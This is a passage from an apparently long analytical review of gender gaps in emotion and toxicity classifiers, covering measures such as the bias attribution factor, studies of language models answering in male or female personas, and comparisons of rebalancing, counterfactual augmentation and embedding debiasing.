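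Annotators may misread men's texts because they are bad at interpreting how men write, in which case better labels would help, or because the texts contain less to interpret. LEIA, one of the nine standard tools, helps to separate these explanations. Aroyehun, Malik and colleagues (2023) trained it on more than six million posts from Vent, an app on which users tag their own moods. No outside reader labelled these posts, yet LEIA was among the tools with significantly higher valence errors for men. Mistaken annotators therefore can't be the whole explanation.

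Skewed training data could still explain LEIA's results, however. Aroyehun and colleagues didn't know the gender of Vent's users. If most of them were women, LEIA may have been trained on more posts by women. Thelwall's experiment with men-only training is better evidence on that point, but it used older classifiers and hotel reviews. Nobody appears to have repeated it with a transformer and posts about feelings.

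### How much the gap could distort a comparison

Researchers often use these classifiers to compare groups, for example to see whether one city's posts are sadder than another's. Smirnov and colleagues introduced the bias attribution factor to estimate how much the gender gap could distort these comparisons. It is the difference that would appear between a group of women and a group of men who had the same feelings.

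Suppose a share f of each group's posts express sadness. The classifier misses a share e of the women's sad posts and e + Δ of the men's. It then detects sadness in f(1 − e) of the women's posts and f(1 − e − Δ) of the men's, so the relative difference is

bias attribution factor = (1 − e) / (1 − e − Δ) − 1

The share f cancels out. If the classifier misses 30% of women's sad posts and 35% of men's, the women appear about 7.7% sadder than the men (0.70 / 0.65 − 1), although they are equally sad.

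The factor exceeded 10% in 48% of the combinations of classifier and mood tag, and the highest values were around 50%. Differences between real groups are usually smaller, because such groups rarely consist entirely of women or men. In a group where a share w of the posts are by women, the classifier in the example detects f(0.65 + 0.05w). That is 0.68f when women write 60% of the posts and 0.67f when they write 40%, a difference of about 1.5%.

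| Women in the two groups | Apparent difference if the factor is 7.7% | Apparent difference if the factor is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 7.7% | 50% |
| 80% and 20% | 4.5% | 27% |
| 60% and 40% | 1.5% | 8.3% |

The published factors therefore describe the extreme case. Smirnov and colleagues compare them with changes that earlier research measured on social media: a 20% rise in anxiety after the election of a Spanish prime minister, a 40% rise in sadness in the United States after the death of the basketball player Kobe Bryant, and an 80% rise in anger after the shootings in Hanau, Germany. Even with a factor of 50%, if the share of women among the people posting rose from 40% to 60%, the apparent rise would be only 8.3%. The gap is a more serious problem for studies that report differences of a few percent or compare women directly with men.

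The formula also leaves out false positives, which can partly hide the gap. Smirnov and colleagues found higher valence errors for men on positive posts as well as negative ones, so classifiers misread more of men's positive posts as negative. Suppose half of each gender's posts are negative. The classifier recognises 70% of the women's negative posts and 65% of the men's, but also labels 10% of the women's positive posts and 13% of the men's as negative. It then counts 40% of the women's posts and 39% of the men's as negative, so the women's share appears 2.6% higher than the men's, rather than the 7.7% higher that the formula gives.

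Thelwall suggests correcting for the gap by measuring accuracy separately for each gender and multiplying men's results by a suitable number, which would be about 1.08 in the example with errors of 30% and 35%. This is a sensible precaution, but it requires knowing each writer's gender and having enough self-labelled texts of the same kind, since a correction based on hotel reviews would be little use for posts about loneliness.

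### Other explanations for the TalkLife result

A mood tag records how the writer felt, which may not be what the text is about. Aroyehun and colleagues examined 50 of LEIA's mistakes on Vent and found that some posts, such as "going for a coffee", gave no sign of the writer's mood. Writers seem to have used the tag to express the feeling and the text to add something else. In a few cases, LEIA's prediction seemed more plausible than the writer's tag.

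If men use TalkLife's mood tag in place of writing about their feelings more often than women do, a program that sees only the text will make more errors on men's posts. That would support the idea that men put fewer feelings into their text. But calling these results "errors" would be slightly unfair, because "neutral" is a reasonable label for "going for a coffee" when the program can't see the tag. The gap might also be smaller on platforms without mood tags, where men who want others to know how they feel have to write it down.

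Topic is another possible cause. Suppose a classifier mislabels 20% of posts about relationships and 40% of posts about games, whoever wrote them. If 70% of women's posts and 50% of men's are about relationships, and the rest are about games, the error rate is 26% for women and 30% for men, even though women and men write about each topic in the same way. Age could have a similar effect if, for example, the men on TalkLife are older than the women and use different slang. Smirnov and colleagues compared posts with the same mood tag but did not match them by topic or age.

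Research on speech also suggests some caution. *Emo-bias* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that classifiers recognised emotions slightly better overall in women's voices, but the direction of the gap varied by emotion and dataset. The gaps tended to follow differences in the mix of emotions in women's and men's training recordings.

The results may also be out of date. The newest posts are from January 2019, and the language models, from 2024 and 2025, were small, with 8 to 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Much larger models are now in common use and might pick up subtler hints, but this would narrow the gap only if men's posts contain such hints. Smirnov and colleagues call their analysis of language models exploratory and did not pre-register it. They used a single prompt with no examples, so a different prompt might have produced a different gap.

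None of this casts much doubt on the gap, which appeared with word lists, trained classifiers and language models. Its cause is much less certain, and Smirnov and colleagues leave that question to future research.

### What psychologists have found

Psychological research on alexithymia, or difficulty identifying and communicating one's feelings, gives some independent reason to expect a difference. *Gender differences in alexithymia* (Mendia, Zumeta and colleagues, 2024) combined 120 studies with 88,721 participants. Smirnov and colleagues cite it as evidence that men consistently report more difficulty describing their feelings to others.

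The difference is modest. In *Engagement in dance is associated with emotional competence in interplay with others*, a study of 5,431 people, men averaged 46.4 for alexithymia and women 41.8. The published statistics imply a gap of a little under half a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man would score higher than a randomly chosen woman about 63% of the time. Education mattered almost as much as gender. Women with less education averaged 44.5, compared with 45.3 for men with more education.

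Some groups show no difference or the opposite one. Among 233 Italian students in *Emotional Skills and Nursing Training*, women reported slightly more difficulty describing their feelings than men did, but the difference was not significant. *Do Emotional Components of Alexithymia Mediate the Interplay between Cyberbullying Victimization and Perpetration?* found higher alexithymia among girls than boys and described earlier results for adolescents as contradictory. If many TalkLife users are teenagers, studies of adults may be a poor guide to how they write.

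Alexithymia questionnaires also have people rate how well they describe their feelings and don't examine what they write. Research on how people express emotion is closer to the question. *From Developmental Timing to Clinical Visibility*, a review of research on children, reports that girls tend to show more positive emotion and more inward feelings, while boys show more outward ones. (Researchers usually count sadness and fear as inward feelings and anger as an outward one.) The differences are small, and the review attributes them to styles of expression rather than emotional capacity.

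If adults write the same way, the TalkLife gap should be smallest for anger. The table gives the bias attribution factor for each mood tag, averaged over all the classifiers, and a simple average for each emotion.

| Emotion | Factor for each mood tag | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Excited 23.7%, happy 9.7% | 16.7% |
| Sadness | Lonely 15.5%, sad 8.6% | 12.1% |
| Affection | Supportive 13.8%, caring 13.3%, loving 7.4% | 11.5% |
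| Fear | Anxious 12.4%, nervous 12.1%, worried 11.7%, afraid 9.1%, stressed 8.5% | 10.8% |
| Anger | Furious 16.6%, angry 5.3%, frustrated 4.1%, annoyed 3.8% | 7.5% |

Anger has the lowest average factor, and the three tags with the lowest factors are all forms of anger. But "furious" has the second-highest factor of all 16 tags, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that men express anger openly. Loneliness also doesn't fit a simple version of the theory well. *A Systematic Review and New Analyses of the Gender-Equality Paradox* reports that men are slightly lonelier than women in some studies, yet classifiers are especially likely to miss loneliness in men's posts. Men may be willing to choose the tag "lonely" without writing about loneliness.

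The ranking is only a rough guide to where women and men differ most, because the factor also depends on how hard a mood is to recognise in general. A five-point gap gives a factor of 7.7% if the classifier misses 30% of women's posts, but 14.3% if it misses 60%. "Excited" could therefore be at the top partly because classifiers often miss excitement in both women's and men's posts.

More expressive writing can be harder to classify. According to *Gender and Emotion*, a psychology textbook chapter from Macmillan, men who are asked how they will feel when they say goodbye to friends after graduation are more likely to say simply that they will feel bad, while women are more likely to expect a mixture of happiness and sadness. A classifier with only positive, negative and neutral labels should get the man's answer right but may well get the woman's wrong. Posts that mix positive and negative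 emotions were a common cause of LEIA's mistakes.

This theory can explain the gap only if women use enough plain emotion words to outweigh such mixtures. Thelwall found words like these in women's hotel and restaurant reviews. Smirnov and colleagues did not report how often women and men used them on TalkLife. Counting them within each mood tag would be a simple test of the theory.

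## The view that language models carry gender stereotypes into the task

Gendered errors could also come from what a classifier learned before it was trained for its task. Developers build most recent classifiers in two stages. In pretraining, a model such as BERT processes a huge amount of ordinary text and learns to fill in missing words. In fine-tuning, it learns one task, such as detecting anger, from a much smaller set of labelled examples.

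Stereotypes can enter during pretraining. If the pretraining text contains "he slammed the door" far more often than "she slammed the door", and "she burst into tears" far more often than "he burst into tears", a model that links men with anger and women with sadness will predict missing words more accurately. Balanced fine-tuning data may not undo the link, because fine-tuning mainly corrects mistakes. If the labelled examples are as clear as "She is furious", the model gets them right whatever it associates with women, so the association remains. It then affects how the model classifies texts like "She didn't say a word all evening", which give few other clues to the emotion.

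If this view is right, changing only the gendered word in a text should change a classifier's answers even after balanced fine-tuning, and the changes should follow stereotypes. The view fits mention gaps best. It doesn't easily explain the author gap on TalkLife, where the programs had no information about who wrote each post, and where word lists, which have no pretraining, showed the same gap as language models.

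### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, built the Equity Evaluation Corpus, 8,640 sentences generated from 11 templates. Seven templates have one slot for a person and one for an emotion word, as in "The conversation with ___ was ___". The person slot takes one of 40 first names or 20 phrases such as "she" and "my son", half of them female. The emotion slot takes one of 20 words, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness, so these templates yield 7 × 60 × 20 = 8,400 sentences. The other four templates, such as "I saw ___ in the market", contain no emotion word and add 4 × 60 = 240.

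Kiritchenko and Mohammad used the corpus in a 2018 contest in which 50 teams built programs to score tweets from 0 to 1, either for the intensity of one emotion or for how positive they were. The teams also had to run their programs on a second test set, and learned only afterwards that it was a test for bias. For each of the 219 submissions, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared 1,584 pairs of scores for sentences that differed only in gender. They set a strict threshold for significance because they were testing so many submissions.

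| Task | Submissions | Higher for women | Higher for men | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 21 | 13 | 12 |
| Fear | 46 | 12 | 23 | 11 |
| Joy | 45 | 25 | 8 | 12 |
| Sadness | 46 | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| Sentiment | 36 | 22 | 9 | 5 |

About three quarters of the emotion submissions and 86% of the sentiment submissions scored one gender significantly higher. The average difference in these submissions was small, at most 0.03, though the largest difference for a single pair was 0.34. With 1,584 pairs, even a tiny average difference can be statistically significant.

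These submissions favoured one gender only on average, although Kiritchenko and Mohammad describe them as doing so consistently. In the 21 anger submissions that scored women higher overall, the woman's sentence scored higher by an average of 0.019 in some pairs and lower by an average of 0.014 in others. In the submissions with no significant difference, changing the gendered word moved anger scores more, by about 0.04, but in both directions, so the changes cancelled out. Most of these submissions were also poor at rating real tweets.

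The results match stereotypes only in part. Kiritchenko and Mohammad link the higher joy scores for women to the belief that women are more emotional, and the higher fear scores for men to the belief that situations involving men are more frightening. But more submissions also gave women the higher anger scores, which contradicts the stereotype of the angry man, and submissions split almost evenly on sadness. The fear result is also hard to interpret, because the corpus mixes sentences like "My son feels terrified" with sentences like "My son made me feel terrified". A link between men and danger would explain a higher score only for the second kind.

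On the 240 sentences without an emotion word, only 29 of the 219 submissions scored the female and male versions significantly differently, partly because there were just 44 pairs to compare. All 13 submissions with a significant difference in joy or sentiment gave the female versions higher scores. This is the study's clearest sign of an association with gender itself, because "I saw my sister in the market" is no more joyful than the same sentence about a brother.

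The contest can't show where the associations came from because the teams combined the training tweets with various outside resources, such as pretrained sentence representations and emotion word lists, and used different learning methods. Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran a baseline that learned only from single words in the training tweets. It gave men higher scores for anger, fear and sadness and women higher scores for sentiment, so task data alone can produce a gap. But most submissions with a significant gap for anger scored women higher. The outside resources or the learning methods may have reversed the direction.

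### Separating the language model from the task data

Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, tried to isolate the effect of pretraining. They fine-tuned seven pretrained models to label film reviews as positive or negative, using three versions of the training data: the original reviews, the reviews with gendered words deleted, and a balanced set with an all-male and an all-female copy of every review. They did this with three lists of gendered words, ranging from five pairs of pronouns to 341 pairs of all kinds, which produced 63 classifiers. To test the classifiers, they rewrote real reviews in all-male and all-female versions and compared the scores, which ranged from 0 to 1.

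Of the 63 classifiers, 41 had a significant preference for the male versions and 16 for the female ones. Jentzsch and Turan found that deleting or balancing the gendered words made no considerable difference, while the choice of pretrained model did. They conclude that the bias comes from pretraining. The result for deleted words is the most persuasive evidence, because a classifier fine-tuned on text without "she" must have learned most of its associations with the word earlier.

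The result for balanced data is less clear than they suggest. These are the figures for the base version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, with the longest word list:

| Training data | Average difference, ignoring direction | Average preference for the male version |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0036 | 0.0020 |
| Gendered words deleted | 0.0038 | 0.0010 |
| Balanced | 0.0027 | 0.0000 |

Balancing removed the overall preference for men, though individual reviews still scored differently in their two versions. The five classifiers that Jentzsch and Turan list as having no significant bias were all trained on balanced data. But with ALBERT, another relative of BERT, and the pronoun list, the preference for men grew from 0.0011 to 0.0021 after balancing.

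The largest of these effects was an average difference of 0.017, too small to change the label of any but the most borderline reviews. The preferences also pointed in different directions, which would be unexpected if every model had learned the same stereotype. Deleting only the pronouns leaves words like "mother" in the data, and a classifier could still learn something about "she" from them.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about toxicity detection. They found that differences in bias between identity terms depended more on how often each term appeared in toxic training comments than on the pretrained model's associations. Using the Wikipedia comments and 50 identity terms from Dixon and colleagues' study, they measured how often a fine-tuned RoBERTa wrongly flagged harmless comments containing each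 term. They then altered the pretrained model, either by adding random noise or by skipping pretraining. This reduced the typical bias slightly, but the largest biases, for terms such as "gay", did not shrink.

Deleting every training comment that mentioned an identity term barely changed the pattern of bias across terms (a correlation of 0.93 between the results before and after). The deletion removed the pattern only when RoBERTa had no pretraining (a correlation of 0.09). Steed and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model had already learned from the web that "gay" is often used as an insult.

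These results suggest that pretraining and task data can each produce the bias without the other, so removing only one source does little to reduce the bias. If so, both studies could be right. But most of the 50 terms have nothing to do with gender, so the results suggest a plausible mechanism for the gap between women and men but don't measure that gap.

Some evidence also suggests that debiasing can carry over from one task to the next. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes fine-tuning a model first with a procedure that reduces bias, then in the ordinary way for the final task. It reports encouraging results from tasks that included hate speech and toxicity detection.

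*Bias after Prompting* (2025) finds that associations in a pretrained model carry over when the model is prompted. Gender bias before and after prompting had a correlation of at least 0.94, but the task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. A model might rely on gender for that task but not for labelling emotions.

### Models answering as a woman or a man

The most widely cited evidence about emotions comes from Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024), in *Angry Men, Sad Women*. They used 7,586 descriptions of emotional events, such as "When I had a serious argument with a dear person", from ISEAR, the international survey on which the enISEAR data was based. They instructed five language models to take the role of a man or a woman and name the main emotion they would feel. They worded the instruction three ways, so each model gave up to 22,758 answers in each role.

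| Model | Anger, as a man | Anger, as a woman | Sadness, as a man | Sadness, as a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,812 | 2,034 | 769 | 972 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2,375 | 877 | 684 | 1,562 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3,270 | 645 | 1,265 | 2,987 |
| Mistral 7B | 3,109 | 2,608 | 2,618 | 3,425 |
| GPT-4 | 1,607 | 878 | 1,550 | 1,689 |
| All five | 13,173 | 7,042 | 6,886 | 10,635 |

All five models named anger more often when answering as a man and sadness more often when answering as a woman. Pride was also more common in the male role, and joy and fear in the female role. The fear result is the opposite of the 2018 contest's, though both sets of researchers interpret theirs as a stereotype. The Llama 2 models account for about 80% of the difference in anger and 75% of the difference in sadness. GPT-4's difference in sadness was only 139 answers, or 0.6% of its total.

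Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues then checked whether the models might simply be right about women and men. They limited Llama 2 13B to the survey's seven emotions and compared its answers with the emotions that people had reported. Dividing the true positive rate by the precision shows how many times the model used a label for each event it really applied to:

| Label and role | True positive rate | Precision | Uses per real case |
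|---|---|---|---|
| Anger, as a man | 0.93 | 0.51 | 1.8 |
| Anger, as a woman | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.6 |
| Sadness, as a man | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| Sadness, as a woman | 0.98 | 0.46 | 2.1 |

When answering as a man, the model named anger almost twice as often as it should have. As a woman, it did the same with sadness and missed half of the cases of anger. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the answers reflect stereotypes rather than people's experiences. The errors are real, but the survey can't show how often women and men feel each emotion in daily life, because it asked people for situations in which they had felt each of seven emotions. Anger therefore makes up roughly a seventh of the events for both genders.

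The bigger problem is that playing a role differs from recognising someone else's emotion. The models were instructed to stay true to the characteristics of a man or a woman, so giving the same answer in both roles could look like a failure to follow instructions. An emotion classifier gets no such instruction and usually receives only a text, often with no sign of who wrote it. Smirnov and colleagues similarly distinguish their results from those of studies that state the gender in the prompt.

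A stereotype could still affect how a model labels an ordinary post if the model guessed the writer's gender. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) tested how well GPT-4o guesses the gender of people who write reviews. When the prompt mentioned emotion, the model guessed "woman" for 86% of the reviews by women and 62% of those by men. If the two groups are the same size, it was right 62% of the time. When the prompt didn't mention emotion, it guessed "woman" for nearly every review. GPT-4o can therefore pick up some gendered cues when prompted to look for them, but this doesn't show that it uses them when it labels emotions.

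In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead had the model act as a reader. GPT-4o wrote 20 scenarios for each of 135 emotion words without using the word itself. Llama 3.1 405B then named the emotion by completing a sentence that began "As a woman, I think" or "As a man, I think". This is closer to simulating an annotator than to labelling a text about a woman or a man.

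Switching the persona from man to woman changed 419 of the 2,700 answers, or about 16%. Some of these changes may be small, because many of the 135 words mean nearly the same thing, and a change from "sadness" to "sorrow" would count. Without any persona, the model chose the exact word only 15.2% of the time, but a word from the right one of six broad groups 87.1% of the time. Some answers would probably change after any rewording of the prompt, and a comparison with a rewording unrelated to gender would have shown how many.

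The model was less accurate with a female persona than with a male one. Okawa and colleagues also tested 60 people, 28 of them women, and the women were more accurate than the men. Both the female persona and the real women tended to mistake anger for fear. The human sample is small, and "accurate" here means matching the emotion GPT-4o had been told to write about, which no person had felt. Even so, the opposite results are a reason not to use a model with a female persona in place of women annotators.

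### Captions with the gender swapped

A fairer way to test recognition is to give the model a description of someone else and change only that person's gender. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, by Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), did this with 1,000 computer-generated captions of photographs. Each caption had a male, a female and a neutral version. Six models, including GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3 70B, picked the person's likely emotions from a list of 26.

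Herbert and colleagues counted how often each model used each label for women and for men, and compared the counts with a chi-square test. They report significant bias in three of the six models: for doubt or confusion in GPT-4o mini, for pleasure in Mistral 7B, and for anticipation and sensitivity in Llama. None of the models showed a significant difference for anger or sadness.

These four results are weaker evidence than they look. The study's main table contains 155 tests, and if gender had no effect, we would expect about eight to be significant by chance at the usual threshold of 0.05. If the tests were independent, an unbiased model would have a 74% chance of at least one significant result among its 26 emotions. The smallest of the four p-values is about 0.004, but a standard correction for 155 tests would require one below about 0.0003.

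The test could also have missed a real effect. It treats the captions about women and those about men as two unrelated samples, when they are the same captions with the gender changed. Suppose a model labels 100 of the captions about men "angry", and after the swap it labels 80 of the same 100 "angry" and no others. An unpaired test compares 100 with 80 and gives a p-value above 0.1. A paired test uses only the 20 captions where the label changed, all in the same direction, which would happen by chance about once in 500,000 times. An unpaired test on paired data would be expected to give fewer significant results than chance predicts.

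Total counts also hide changes that cancel out, so the study neither establishes nor rules out a gender bias in emotion recognition. A paired analysis of the answers the team already has would be much more informative.

One small pattern does fit the stereotype that women are more emotional. Five of the six models assigned more emotion labels in total to women than to men. The largest difference among the five was Mistral's, at 3% (3,008 labels against 2,920), and GPT-4o mini's was only three labels out of more than 4,700. TinyLlama, the smallest model, assigned more labels to men.

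### Prompting against fine-tuning

Herbert and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from Mistral. In one prompt, they told the model to disregard any gender bias. In another, they gave it two example captions that differed only in gender and had the same labels. In a third, they asked for step-by-step reasoning. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on 100 other captions, each in a male and a female version with the same labels, a small-scale form of counterfactual data augmentation.

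| Method | Emotions with a significant difference, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| No debiasing | 1 |
| Instruction to disregard bias | 1 (borderline) |
| Paired examples in the prompt | 5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1 |
| Fine-tuning | 0 |

The paper concludes that prompting doesn't work and that meaningful reductions in bias require training. But there was very little measured bias to remove. Fine-tuning reduced the number of emotions with significant bias only from one to zero, and chance alone would produce about one.

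The full results are slightly more favourable to fine-tuning than the table. The test statistic, which rises with the difference between women and men, was lower after fine-tuning for 19 of the 26 emotions, so fine-tuning probably did make the model's answers more alike. The increase from one to five with paired examples is also harder to attribute to chance, though Herbert and colleagues tried only one pair. It would be sensible to check that examples in a prompt don't make things worse before using them. The study doesn't show that fine-tuning makes the labels more accurate, because it never compared the models' answers with the correct ones.

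A further experiment suggests that a small amount of task data can change the answers a model learned to give in pretraining. Herbert and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Mistral on 200 captions about women and another on 200 about men, then tested both on the 1,000 neutral captions. The copy trained on men used "disquietment" 188 times, compared with 76 for the other copy, while the copy trained on women used "suffering" 79 times, compared with 20. The counts for anger and sadness hardly differed between the copies. Some of the differences may come from which photographs happened to be in each set. A third copy, trained on another 200 captions about women, would have helped to show how much.

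### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a test of gender bias in emotion recognition with models released in 2026. The newest model in the caption study is GPT-5 mini, released in 2025, and the role-playing results for anger and sadness come mostly from Llama 2, released in 2023.

Tests on related tasks suggest that language models still carry gendered associations. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) examined ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026. The models guessed whether a woman or a man had produced stereotyped phrases, and judged moral dilemmas in which one person is sacrificed for others. Bias was common but varied greatly between models, so results for one model may not apply to another.

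*Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) studied persuasive messages written by language models. Llama 3.3 put more caring and more sadness into messages about climate policy when the intended reader was a woman. The same model showed no significant difference in sadness when it labelled the swapped captions, so a stereotype in a model's writing need not appear in its emotion labels.

The closest recent work to emotion recognition is *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026), which changes the genders of the people in stories of personal conflict. In one part, models including GPT-5 mini rated the narrator's opponent from 1 to 10 on several measures, such as how much harm or distress that person had experienced. This rating combines how someone feels with how badly they were treated, so a difference between women and men could come from either.

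## Does rebalancing close the gap? Evidence from competing remedies

Comparing remedies is a way to test the four accounts of the gap, because they imply different results. If skewed training data causes the gap, rebalancing should close it. If the annotators cause it, new labels should close it. If it comes from stereotypes in the pretrained model, developers have to change that model. If one gender's texts contain less evidence of feeling, no change to the training should help much. However, "rebalancing" covers several operations that do different things.

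### Four operations called rebalancing

The training data that Chen and colleagues took from Civil Comments makes the differences easy to see:

| | Toxic | Harmless | Toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments about women | 2,504 | 22,465 | 10.0% |
| Comments about men | 2,123 | 15,431 | 12.1% |

Developers could equalise the number of comments about each gender by randomly deleting 7,415 about women. This might help if the classifier had seen too few comments about men. But the toxic shares would still be 10.0% and 12.1%, so gender would predict the label as well as before.

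Equalising the label rates across genders removes that link. Deleting 403 toxic comments about men, for example, would bring their toxic share down to 10.0% too.

Reweighting can achieve the same balance without deleting anything. Each comment gets a weight:

weight = (share of comments about that gender × share with that label) / share with both

The weights are 1.09 for toxic comments about women, 0.90 for toxic comments about men, 0.99 for harmless comments about women and 1.01 for harmless comments about men. In training, a mistake on a toxic comment about a woman therefore counts about a fifth more than one on a toxic comment about a man.

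Counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of comments with the gendered words swapped, goes further by giving "she" and "he" the same surrounding words as well as the same share of toxic comments. But real comments about women and men still differ in other ways, such as topic.

All four operations could affect the mention gap. The first three could also affect the author gap, provided the platform knows who its authors are. Swapped copies can't, because they change only who a text is about. None of the four changes whose judgements the labels record, so none is likely to close the annotator gap.

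### Equal numbers are not enough

*Balancing out Bias* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) compared several kinds of balance on the task of predicting which of 28 occupations a person has from their online biography. The study measures a mention gap, because the gender is that of the person described, but it does not cover toxicity or emotion. It combined the true positive rate gaps for the 28 occupations as Chen and colleagues did.

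| Balance in the training data | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| Equal numbers of women and men overall | 82.3% | 15.6 |
| Equal numbers of women and men within each occupation | 79.4% | 9.7 |
| Equal numbers for every combination of gender and occupation | 74.7% | 7.4 |

Equalizing the overall numbers of women and men made almost no difference, because the dataset was already close to even and the classifier had learned that nurses are mostly women and surgeons mostly men. Balancing the numbers within each occupation reduced the gap by about 40% but lowered accuracy by three points.

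The balancing method also matters. Han and colleagues got the 9.7-point gap by deleting biographies, which left 37,000 of 257,000. When they instead weighted the biographies to aim for the same balance, the gap was 13.9 points and accuracy fell to 75.7%. Weighting worked better for the last row of the table, because deletion would have left only 5,000 biographies.

Han and colleagues ran a second test on sentiment analysis, with tweets in African American English and standard American English. The training data had equal numbers of tweets in each dialect and equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, but 80% of the African American English tweets were happy and 80% of the standard American English tweets were sad. A classifier trained on this data had a gap of 31.0 points between the dialects. After they balanced the labels within each dialect, the gap was still 21.5 points.

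Removing the skew left two thirds of the gap between dialects, which suggests that rebalancing may not fully close the author gap either. The dialects may differ in how clearly a tweet reveals its writer's mood, or the software that other researchers had trained to turn tweets into numbers may have handled one dialect worse.

### Fixing one kind of gap can widen the other

Chen and colleagues trained BERT to detect toxicity using methods aimed at both kinds of fairness, alone and in combination. Duplicating comments, deleting comments and reweighting aim at statistical fairness, while swapped copies aim at causal fairness. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, averaged over five training runs. A positive number means BERT was right more often for women.

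| Training | Toxic, real comments | Toxic, words swapped | Harmless, real comments | Harmless, words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | −2.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 | −0.7 |
| Duplicating comments | 2.2 | 5.2 | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| Deleting comments | 1.6 | 4.6 | 0.4 | −1.3 |
| Reweighting | 2.1 | 4.9 | 0.4 | −1.1 |
| Swapped copies | −2.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Duplicating and swapped copies | −1.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
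| Deleting and swapped copies | −1.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Reweighting and swapped copies | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

Without a remedy, the two measures show gaps in opposite directions. BERT caught a smaller share of the toxic comments about women than of those about men. But when Chen and colleagues swapped the gendered words in a toxic comment, BERT was more likely to catch the female version than the male one. Toxic comments about women were probably harder to detect for other reasons, such as milder language, and the female words partly offset this.

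The three statistical methods shrank the gaps on real comments but roughly doubled the gap on swapped toxic comments. This is probably because comments about women were less often toxic, so equalising the label rates gives toxic comments about women more influence. The classifier then learns to treat female words as a stronger sign of toxicity. It catches more toxic comments about women, which narrows the gaps on real comments, but it relies more on gender to do so.

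Swapped copies, by contrast, nearly closed the causal gaps but left the statistical gaps about the same. Chen and colleagues conclude that methods aimed at one kind of gap make the other kind worse. The evidence for this is strong for the statistical methods but weak for swapped copies, which changed the statistical gaps by less than those gaps normally vary between training runs.

The gaps on real toxic comments are also imprecise. If the test set has the same proportions as the training set, it contains only about 320 toxic comments about women and 270 about men, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of three or four points. Repeating the training five times doesn't solve this problem, because every run uses the same test comments. The gaps on swapped comments are more reliable, since each comment is compared with its own swapped copy.

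Combining the methods worked best. Reweighting with swapped copies reduced all four gaps to about one point or less, and the AUC stayed at 0.93. However, the researchers had to try several ways of combining them. Giving each copy the same weight as its original worked for biographies but did little to reduce the statistical gap in toxicity.

On biographies the two aims did not conflict:

| Training (BERT) | Accuracy | Statistical gap | Causal gap |
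|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 95.6% | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Deleting biographies | 95.0% | 5.3 | 0.6 |
| Reweighting | 95.5% | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Swapped copies | 95.7% | 6.5 | 0.1 |
| Reweighting and swapped copies | 95.8% | 4.6 | 0.1 |

Here the label rates differ greatly between women and men, and the classifier's use of gendered words follows the same pattern, so reweighting reduces both gaps. But even the best method left about 60% of the statistical gap in place.

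Chen and colleagues also tested a version of ALBERT pretrained with swapped copies. After ordinary fine-tuning on biographies, its statistical gap was 8.4 points, compared with 7.9 for the normal version, and its causal gap was 2.8, compared with 2.6. Removing gender associations from pretraining did not help while the task data still contained them. This counts against the view that stereotypes in the language model are the main cause, at least for a task as skewed as this one.

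### A second test on toxic comments

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, also trained BERT on Civil Comments and tried six remedies. Their figures for gender, in percentage points and without direction, include these:

| Training | Accuracy | False negative gap | False positive gap | Average change when gender is swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 88.1% | 12.0 | 0.0 | 0.66 |
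| Equal numbers per gender | 87.3% | 5.4 | 1.7 | 0.42 |
| Equal label rates | 87.0% | 7.3 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| Swapped copies | 86.7% | 7.6 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Dropout | 88.2% | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.52 |

As in the previous study, equalising the label rates made the classifier more sensitive to gendered words, while adding swapped copies made it less sensitive. Every remedy reduced the false negative gap but increased the false positive gap, which had been almost zero.

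Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, reduced false negatives the most. It is a general way to stop a network from memorising its training examples, and it doesn't use gender information. It still beat all three forms of rebalancing, which suggests either that overfitting caused much of the gap or that these numbers are noisy. Noise is a serious possibility because the gap probably depends on a few hundred toxic comments per gender.

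### Debiased word vectors can make the gap wider

Another approach is to remove gender from the word embeddings a classifier starts with. The standard method finds the direction in which pairs like "he" and "she" differ, and subtracts that component from each ordinary word:

w′ = w − (w · g)g

Here w is the list of numbers that represents a word, and g is the gender direction, with length 1. "Nurse" ends up no closer to "she" than to "he". Words about gender, such as "she" and "brother", keep their gender component.

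Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) tested this on the same biographies in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*. Bolukbasi had helped invent the standard method.

| Embeddings | Accuracy | Average true positive rate gap | Gender guessed correctly from the classifier's representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8% | 9.1 points | 86% |
| Gendered words deleted from the text | 80.4% | 7.0 points | 68% |
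| Standard debiasing | 80.7% | 11.9 points | 88% |
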